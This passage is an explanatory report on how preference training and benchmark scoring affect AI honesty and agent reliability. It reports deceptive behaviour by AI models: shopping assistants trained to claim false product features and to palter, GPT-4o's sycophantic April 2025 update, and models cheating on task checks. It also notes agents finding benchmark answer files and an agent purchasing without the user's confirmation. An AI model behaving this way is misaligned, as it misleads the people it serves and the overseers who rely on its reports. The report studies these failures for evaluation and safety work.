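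They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, from their earlier experiment. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes that experiment, in which a customer who needs a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, chooses among three products. The assistant has a table of the products' features, with some entries marked unspecified, but the customer can't see it and has to ask. A judge then compares two such conversations without learning whether the purchase met the customer's needs.

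Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged in place of human customers. The 10,000 training comparisons came from its preferences, so these results concern the method of collecting feedback more than the habits of real customers.

Training made the assistant claim that products had desirable features almost regardless of the table's contents. When the table didn't specify the requested feature, the Llama 3 model claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table ruled the feature out, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The Llama 2 model's rates rose similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% and from 18.8% to 70.9%.

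To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts or merely stopped reporting them, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its internal beliefs. They estimated a belief, p, from the probability the model gave to an answer when they put the matter to it as a multiple-choice question. They then set y to 1 if the model claimed the statement was true and 0 if it claimed it was false, and defined

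Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is 0 when the model's claims exactly match its beliefs or exactly reverse them, as a consistent liar's would, and near 1 when the claims have almost nothing to do with the beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model still had much of the information but was less committed to reporting it. The evidence depends on treating a multiple-choice answer as a belief, which is a crude measure, but it suggests that the false claims weren't simply the result of confusion.

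More than 80% of the trained model's responses earned the top rating of five, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase. Four misleading forms of speech also became more common. The table lists the reported increases, which appear to be in percentage points.

| Form of speech | Shopping | 100 assistant roles | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: fluent praise with no substance | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
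| Weasel words: vague phrases that avoid a firm claim | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering: true statements chosen to mislead | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims: assertions without evidence | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

The models were trained only on the shopping task. The second column covers 2,400 scenarios in which an assistant sells a product or gives advice, and the third covers political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. The habit carried over to both but was much weaker, so the shopping figures are a poor guide to the effects of general training.

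Another language model, o3-mini, decided whether a response contained each form. The team compared its labels with the judgements of 1,200 people in one study and 300 in another, and the labels matched the majority 70–90% of the time. But the people barely agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The counts of false product claims are more reliable because those claims can be checked against the table.

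The misleading advice led to bad purchases. The researchers scored a suitable purchase between 0 and 1 depending on its price, an unsuitable one as −1, and buying nothing as 0. Other things being equal, a response that contained paltering lowered this score by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. Weasel words no longer did measurable harm after training. In the earlier experiment, Liang and colleagues found that the Llama 2 model's average score in the shopping task fell below zero as training went on, while satisfaction kept rising, so the simulated customers would have done better on average to buy nothing.

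### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o provides evidence from a deployed product and real users' ratings. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

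OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

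This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that a bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements that separate their effects. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The episode also doesn't show that hired evaluators' ratings cause the same problem, because OpenAI didn't say what the primary signal consisted of, and that signal worked against the shift.

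Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, much the same kind of evidence as the new reward used. Agreeing with users could therefore raise both the training reward and the trial's results. None of the evaluations that decided the release measured sycophancy specifically.

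Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, although their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable figures. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. It also said it would treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials look good.

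### Where preference training improved accuracy

Training on preferences sometimes improves accuracy too. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, training against the general reward model, which had learned from ordinary users' preferences, raised accuracy on the reading questions by more than 20 points.

In both cases, the judge, human or model, had the relevant text. Accuracy didn't improve in the original reading experiment, where the reward model did not have the passage, and honesty collapsed in the shopping task, where the judge did not have the feature table. These studies differ in too many other ways to prove that access to the facts caused the different results, but the theory of partial observability predicts this pattern.

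People also need time to read what they have access to. The people in the study by Wen and colleagues had the whole passage and still got many verdicts wrong, because three minutes was too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. Someone with so little time may miss a fact in a long document, just as they would if it were hidden.

### From chat answers to actions

There is good evidence that, in chat, approval can rise while accuracy stays the same or honesty falls, and that the people giving the approval may not notice. The size of the effect in today's largest models is much less certain, because the controlled experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, several of them from 2023. GPT-4o was much larger, but OpenAI published no rates for it.

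The implications of these results for agents are less clear. When software acts without review, a persuasive error does no more immediate harm than a clumsy one. If an overnight agent refunds the wrong amount, the shop loses the same money however well the agent explains the refund. Going by Wen and colleagues' figures, software that used only the models' answers would have performed about as well after RLHF as before. But its owner might have become more willing to run it unattended. For example, if a shop's clerks rate a month of draft refunds before the shop stops reviewing them, a more persuasive model could pass that trial without making fewer mistakes.

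The shopping assistant's behaviour would be more directly harmful in an agent. A customer who hears that a television has an 8K screen can still check the specifications. An agent that marks goods as received when the warehouse record is blank creates a false entry that can cause errors in its later steps. None of these studies tested this, because their models only wrote answers or single programs, without using tools over many steps or seeing the results of earlier actions. The studies also didn't measure whether the models would stop when information was missing. An agent may also get corrections that the shopping assistant never had, for instance when a payment system rejects a duplicate refund.

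## What does reliability mean for software that runs unattended?

A shop that lets an agent pay refunds overnight needs to know more than how often the agent is right. It also needs to know whether the agent decides the same claim the same way twice, whether unusual wording leads it to a wrong decision, whether it can tell doubtful cases from clear ones, and how much its mistakes cost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures these qualities as consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The same four appear under various names in the standards for aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and process control.

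Engineers in those fields define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it isn't clear what counts as a failure. There is no fixed list of the requests it will receive, and the software and data around it keep changing. Their measures therefore describe how an agent behaved in tests and don't guarantee how it will behave in use.

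### Two agents with the same success rate

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, p. The score is

C_out = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if the runs split evenly. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the success rate.

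Two other measures use repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several programs and keep one that works. An agent that pays refunds can't do this, because its first attempt takes effect.

Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. One always fails the same 10% of tasks, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any given task.

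| | Fails the same tenth every time | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

If the first agent always fails on orders paid partly by gift card, repeated tests will expose the pattern, and the shop can send those orders to a clerk. The agent then handles the rest without error. With the second agent, sending any tenth of the orders to a clerk still leaves a 10% failure rate on the others, and a correct refund on Monday doesn't mean the agent will handle an identical claim correctly on Tuesday. The first agent's advantage depends on the shop recognising the bad tenth in advance. If the failing orders have nothing visible in common, consistency helps only when the same order comes up again.

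Repeated runs can reduce random failures, but not fixed ones. If the shop runs the second agent three times on each claim and follows the majority, its failure rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, provided that the failures are independent and each decision is a yes or no. Voting doesn't help the first agent, because it fails the same way on every run. Voting also triples the cost, and it works only if the agent can decide before any money is transferred.

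Ratings of single outputs can't distinguish the two agents, because an evaluator who sees one output per task finds one bad output in ten from either. The RLHF objective averages reward over prompts and outputs, so both agents get the same value if all correct outputs earn the same reward and all wrong outputs earn the same lower reward. InstructGPT's evaluators saw some of the variation when they ranked outputs for the same prompt, but the reward model scored each output separately.

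Real agents fall between these two extremes. Sierra, whose researchers released the τ-bench test of customer service agents in 2024, reports that early agents based on models such as GPT-4 succeeded on fewer than 50% of tasks. When the agents had to complete the same task eight times in a row, their success rate fell to about 25%. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the rate would have been only 0.4%. The agents therefore completed some tasks reliably, but roughly half of their successes came from tasks that they sometimes failed.

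Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar actions in a similar sequence on each run and uses a similar amount of time and computing. An auditor can follow an agent more easily if it always checks the order before paying. The researchers accept that consistency isn't always welcome, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

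Robustness compares an agent's success under altered conditions with its success under normal ones. For tool faults, such as a payment system that times out, the score is

R_fault = min(success rate with faults / normal success rate, 1)

The researchers calculate the same ratio for reworded instructions and for format changes, such as a database that starts writing dates differently. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 60% when customers reword their requests, it scores 0.75. The ratio doesn't depend on the starting success rate, so an agent that seldom succeeds can still score 1.

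Rabanser and colleagues test each kind of disturbance separately. In practice, an oddly worded request can arrive while the payment system is failing. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) therefore measures success as a joint function of the number of repeated runs, the degree of rewording and the rate of faults.

### Knowing which results to doubt

For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 when it finishes a task. Calibration measures how well these ratings match its success rate. The researchers sort the tasks into bins by confidence and compute

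P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, c̄_b is the average confidence in the bin, and ȳ_b is the share of its tasks that succeeded. Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds. It assigns 95% confidence to 60 of them and gets 54 right (90%). It assigns 70% confidence to the other 40 and gets 20 right (50%). The gaps between confidence and success rate are 5 and 20 points, so P_cal = 1 − (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.89.

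A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to pick out its mistakes. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings give the shop no reason to hold back one refund more than another. Discrimination, a separate measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, and a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that must decide when to stop or ask needs discrimination more than calibration.

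The overall predictability score combines both qualities. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is a version of the Brier score, which forecasters use to judge probability estimates.

### How much harm a failure does

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how serious the breaches are. In the customer service tests, the rules include charging and refunding correct amounts, verifying the customer's identity, and changing bookings only with permission. The score is

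R_saf = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

GPT-4o, a language model, checks the record of each run for violations. Each violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and a task with several violations gets the severity of the worst one.

An agent that breaks a minor rule in 10% of tasks gets a safety score of 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 2.5% of tasks gets the same score, though a business would certainly refuse the second agent even if it tolerated the first. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because they don't want good results elsewhere to hide rare disasters. But the safety score is also an average and can hide them too. Its highest weight is only four times its lowest, whereas deleting a customer database might cost thousands of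 times as much as misnaming a folder.

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the severity of agent failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A test of modest size will probably include none of the catastrophic failures, so it will underestimate the average severity.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers, changing bookings and paying refunds. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

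Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. Any remaining variation came from other sources, such as rounding differences on busy servers. The researchers warn that their results may therefore overestimate reliability in ordinary use, where a higher temperature sometimes improves accuracy. They also tried five rewordings of every instruction and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%.

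Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order. Most handled tool faults well, but several still did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.

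Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence usually helped no more than setting aside tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

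The newest models in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The results don't cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models.

The tracker also documents two corrections to the first version of the study. The team fixed the original consistency formula, which gave zero to every task whose runs weren't unanimous. Some agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers, either in a file stored beside the task or on websites that host the benchmark, and the team closed the leaks it had found.

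The following scores on the 26 τ-bench tasks come from three Princeton University pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
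| Share of tasks without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

With five runs per task, these consistency scores mean that two runs of the same task ended differently about 15% of the time for Claude 3 Haiku, 13% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for GPT-5.5. The success rate almost quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model, to GPT-5.5, the strongest, while disagreement between runs fell by little more than a quarter. When two Claude 3 Haiku runs agreed, it was mostly because both had failed.

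GPT-5.5's overall predictability score of 0.844 makes its confidence ratings look better than they are. An agent with the same success rate that gave every task a confidence of 79.5% would have scored 0.837. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, below the 0.761 it would have scored with a constant rating. About half of the improvement between the two models therefore came from succeeding more often, which raises the score even if the ratings carry no information about individual tasks. This measure therefore depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it.

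Growth in accuracy and reliability is also hard to compare because the two are measured on different scales. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks across both benchmarks and has an overall reliability of 0.69. The most accurate succeeds on 80.0% and has a reliability of 0.85. Its failure rate is about a quarter of the weaker agent's, while its shortfall from perfect reliability is about half. Reliability has therefore improved less by this measure too, though whether the improvement is "small" is a matter of judgement. The study used only two benchmarks, with a single set of supporting software for each, so the results could differ for other kinds of work.

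### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the pair of 90% agents does. A perfectly accurate agent would be reliable, since it would always succeed and could truthfully report complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to keep making benchmarks harder as models improve, so models should continue to fall short.

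The objection has some merit even before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with an average success rate of a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so high accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency. Processing a shop's refunds also doesn't get harder when researchers write a harder benchmark. On a fixed and fairly simple job like this, an agent might become accurate enough that consistency is nearly guaranteed.

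High accuracy still doesn't limit how much harm the remaining failures do. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time may fail the other 1% by sending emails late or by paying the wrong people. Accuracy on a test is also weak evidence of how the agent will handle requests and faults that the test left out. The objection is therefore much stronger for consistency than for safety or robustness.

### Errors over many steps

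If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the job, it completes a 100-step job with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 90% of such jobs, it would have to make no more than about one error in every 950 steps.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and never repaired, but an agent that notices a mistake can often repair it. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of finishing the 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

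The fault tests by Rabanser and colleagues show how much it matters that an agent can recover from faults. If each tool call has a 20% chance of failing, a task with ten calls has only an 11% chance of avoiding every fault. An agent that couldn't recover would fail most such tasks. Yet GPT-5.5 succeeded on τ-bench at least as often with injected faults as without them.

But a tool that times out usually returns an error message, while nothing alerts the agent to a false record it has made. Such unnoticed errors can lead to others, which makes long jobs riskier than the simple calculation implies. Some mistakes are also hard to undo even if the agent notices them, such as a refund to a customer who has since closed the account. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* therefore treats recoverability as a further quality to measure in systems that change the world around them or keep a memory.

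### What time horizons reveal about longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how their success rate changes with the length of a software task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed at a given rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success.

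Suppose a model fails at a constant rate λ for every minute of human work in a task. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−λt), and

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of o3, then one of the leading models, at about 110 minutes. If its failure rate were constant throughout a task, o3 would have an 80% horizon of 35 minutes and a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half. Later models have much longer horizons, but the proportions would be the same. A long 50% horizon should therefore give little reassurance to a shop that needs 99% success.

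According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to its success against the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. This method doesn't assume a constant failure rate, so the steepness of the fitted curve determines the ratio between the two horizons. A constant failure rate would give a ratio of 0.32. A lower ratio would mean that success declines more gradually, with the model failing some short tasks and completing some very long ones, while a higher ratio would mean that the failure rate grows as tasks get longer.

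The ratio is harder to interpret than this suggests, because human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model's 80% horizon is within the 2-to-30-minute range and its 50% horizon is above it, the ratio may be low for this reason alone, so a ratio other than 0.32 doesn't by itself show that errors compound at a changing rate.

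The horizons also measure performance on a particular kind of work. METR's original tasks had results that a program could check, and a model can inflate its horizon by cheating on the check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

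*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, examines OpenAI's data on research tasks inside the company. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. Research is messier than routine work such as processing refunds, so the data may understate progress on routine jobs. They still suggest that an operator should measure success on the actual work instead of inferring it from a general benchmark.

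### How much testing to do before removing the checks

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. Coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their suggestions. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant, but the researchers consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system. They recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to real use.

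Suppose a shop tries an agent on n independent refunds and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. After 300 refunds without a failure, it could still be 1%, which would mean two wrong refunds a night in a shop that handles 200. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 refunds without a failure. If one failure turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the shop needs about 4,700.

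By this rule, even a perfect score on the 26 cleaned τ-bench tasks would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 11%. Running each task five times doesn't provide 130 independent tests, because a consistent agent will mostly repeat its earlier results. The extra runs show how much its results vary, but very little about how it would do on other tasks. To lower that limit, the shop needs new cases drawn from the work the agent will do.

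Aviation shows the limits of testing. Certification aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation standards therefore also require engineers to analyse how a system can fail, and to show that flight-critical software behaves the same way every time. A shop can accept far more risk on an ordinary refund, but it faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale with its worst possible mistakes, such as an agent deleting the order database. It would do better to deny the agent permission to delete the database than to try to prove by testing that the mistake is rare enough.

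The 3/n rule also assumes that future work resembles the trial. If the developer updates the model, or the shop changes its returns policy, earlier results may no longer apply and the count should start again. A trial in a quiet month may contain few of the disputes that follow Christmas.

Finally, the rule applies to all failures, but the shop can count only those it notices. If reviewers catch a share d of the failures, finding none in n refunds gives an upper limit of about 3/(d·n) on the failure rate. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people missed about 30% of wrong programs before the model's training and 48% after. If the shop's clerks missed wrong refunds at those rates, 300 approvals in a row would give an upper limit of about 1.4% before training and 1.9% after. A model that has become better at winning approval therefore needs a longer trial to support the same conclusion,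 unless the clerks check its refunds against records it didn't write, such as the warehouse's log of returned goods.

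## What is lost when nobody reviews the output?

A reviewer stops some of a system's mistakes before they take effect. An organization that removes the reviewer loses that protection. It can't use its past error record to measure the loss, because that record reflects both how often the system was wrong and how often the reviewer noticed.

### The reviewer as a filter

Let c be the share of outputs that are correct and f the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer passes, which is the false positive rate. As a share of all outputs, the errors that take effect are

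with a reviewer: (1 − c) · f
with no reviewer: 1 − c

Suppose that 60% of a system's outputs are correct and that f is either 0.41 or 0.65, the rates Wen and colleagues measured before and after training in one of their reading experiments. The results are only illustrative, because the 60% is assumed and a clerk checking refunds may do better or worse than a person checking answers about a long passage.

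| | Errors the reviewer stops | Errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passes 41% of wrong outputs | 24% | 16% |
| Reviewer passes 65% of wrong outputs | 14% | 26% |
| No reviewer | 0% | 40% |

The system is equally accurate in every row. If training for approval makes its wrong outputs more convincing and changes nothing else, ten more outputs in every hundred do harm. The system's accuracy would have to rise from 60% to about 75% to bring the share of harmful outputs back to 16%.

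Good results under review also don't carry over to unattended use. Removing the reviewer multiplies the error rate by 1/f, which is 2.4 in the first row and 1.5 in the second. The better the reviewer was, the larger the increase. If software gets 20% of refunds wrong and a clerk catches nine in ten of those errors, the shop gets 2% wrong. If the shop takes 2% to be the software's own error rate and reassigns the clerk, errors rise tenfold. To avoid this, it needs to count the refunds the clerk rejected or corrected as well as later complaints.

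Human review also works as a filter only if it happens before the system acts. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

The formula leaves out some of what a reviewer does. She sometimes rejects correct outputs, which wastes time. She also knows things the system doesn't, for example that the warehouse scanner broke on Tuesday, and can supply that information when a case looks odd. An unattended system has to manage without it or stop and ask.

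### When stopping to ask is worthwhile

Let p be the system's chance of being right if it goes ahead, L the loss from an uncorrected error, and k the cost of interrupting someone. Going ahead costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs k, assuming that the answer settles the matter. The system should therefore ask when

(1 − p)L > k, or equivalently p < 1 − k/L

Suppose a chat user asks for a price in dollars without saying whether she means American or Canadian ones. If the assistant guesses wrong, she takes 20 seconds to notice and correct the mistake. Answering a question about which she meant would take her 10 seconds. The assistant should therefore guess if its chance of being right is above 1 − 10/20 = 50%.

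Suppose an overnight agent isn't sure which of two accounts should receive a refund. Correcting a wrong payment would cost the shop $200, and leaving the case for a clerk in the morning would cost $10 in staff time and delay. Both costs are higher than in the chat, but the cost of a mistake has risen much more than the cost of asking. The agent should ask unless it is at least 95% sure.

Unattended work doesn't always require more questions. If the agent could ask only by stopping the run and phoning a manager at 3 a.m., k might be $150, and the threshold would fall to 25%. A shop can keep k low by letting the agent set one case aside and continue with the others.

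An answer may also leave some doubt, raising the chance of success only from p to q. Asking is then worthwhile when (q − p)L > k. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent similarly asks only when it expects the answer to reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its later use of tools.

### Why ratings of single replies set the wrong threshold

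In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended after one reply. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because the evaluator sees a reply that hasn't done the task but not the better work that would have followed the user's answer. Some newer methods reward whole conversations to correct this.

A wrong reply also loses approval only if the evaluator notices the error. Suppose evaluators approve every correct reply and a share f of the wrong ones. A system that goes ahead then earns approval with probability

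p + (1 − p)f

If p is 60%, this comes to 76% when f is 0.41 and 86% when f is 0.65. Training favours the guess unless evaluators approve the question more often than that. The more convincing a model becomes when it is wrong, the more training therefore favours guessing over asking.

This formula doesn't include L or k. The evaluator doesn't know whether the reply will go to a chat user or straight into a payment system, so the same ratings shape the model's behaviour in both cases. Yet the right thresholds in the two examples were 50% and 95%.

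It is less clear how much evaluators dislike doubt. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that they mark down replies that admit uncertainty, and that this trains models to sound as if they know. The paper is philosophical and presents no rating data of its own. Wen and colleagues cite Hosking and colleagues (2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. That supports part of the claim, but it doesn't directly show that people reject honest questions.

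InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, and OpenAI's team suspected this was partly because evaluators had been told to reward humility. This suggests that ratings can also push a model towards caution, though InstructGPT didn't learn from them which questions called for it.

DeVilling also distinguishes having a sensible degree of confidence from expressing it. A model might be 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and get 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states every answer flatly, the user has no warning about the 15 that are wrong. Likewise, an overnight agent's doubts protect the shop only if the agent acts on them.

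### Scoring that rewards guessing

Like human ratings, benchmarks can create this pressure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. In the terms used above, stopping and making an error each forfeit one point, so k equals L and the threshold is zero.

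Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's changes to real software pass tests. The tenth benchmark, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. The expected score for answering is

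p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Put the other way round, a penalty of m points makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of m/(1 + m).

| Points deducted for an error | Confidence at which answering breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 breaks even at 67%.)

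The chat example corresponds to a penalty of 1 and the overnight refund to a penalty of 19. If the threshold is stated, one model can behave well in both cases. Otherwise, a model cautious enough for refunds would annoy chat users. Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties should ideally match the real harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because harm depends on the application. A shop testing an agent for its own returns department doesn't have this problem because it can estimate both costs.

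The argument proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under this scoring, but not that the scoring caused any particular model to guess. Examples of guessing are easy to find. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also cite work in which RLHF and related methods reduced hallucinations, or confident falsehoods. Preference training can thus remove some false beliefs while benchmark scoring still favours guessing over answering "I don't know".

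### Confidence before and after preference training

To apply any threshold, a system needs a reasonable estimate of p. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, often have one. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Its confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards. OpenAI also reported that this training improved GPT-4's factual accuracy, so a model can become more accurate while getting worse at judging its own accuracy.

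Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and that A is right on 70% of such questions and B on the rest. If the model picks answers by these probabilities, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always says A, it is right 70% of the time and earns more reward. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this somewhat. Always answering A raises accuracy by 12 points, but the model's probabilities no longer show that A is wrong on 30% of these questions.

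Training a model to predict text has the opposite effect. A base model that gave 70% probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time could reduce its training loss by lowering that probability, so training tends to correct the mismatch. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop and test this explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked each model the same question 50 times, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 tests, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Many of the models that had further training were overconfident.

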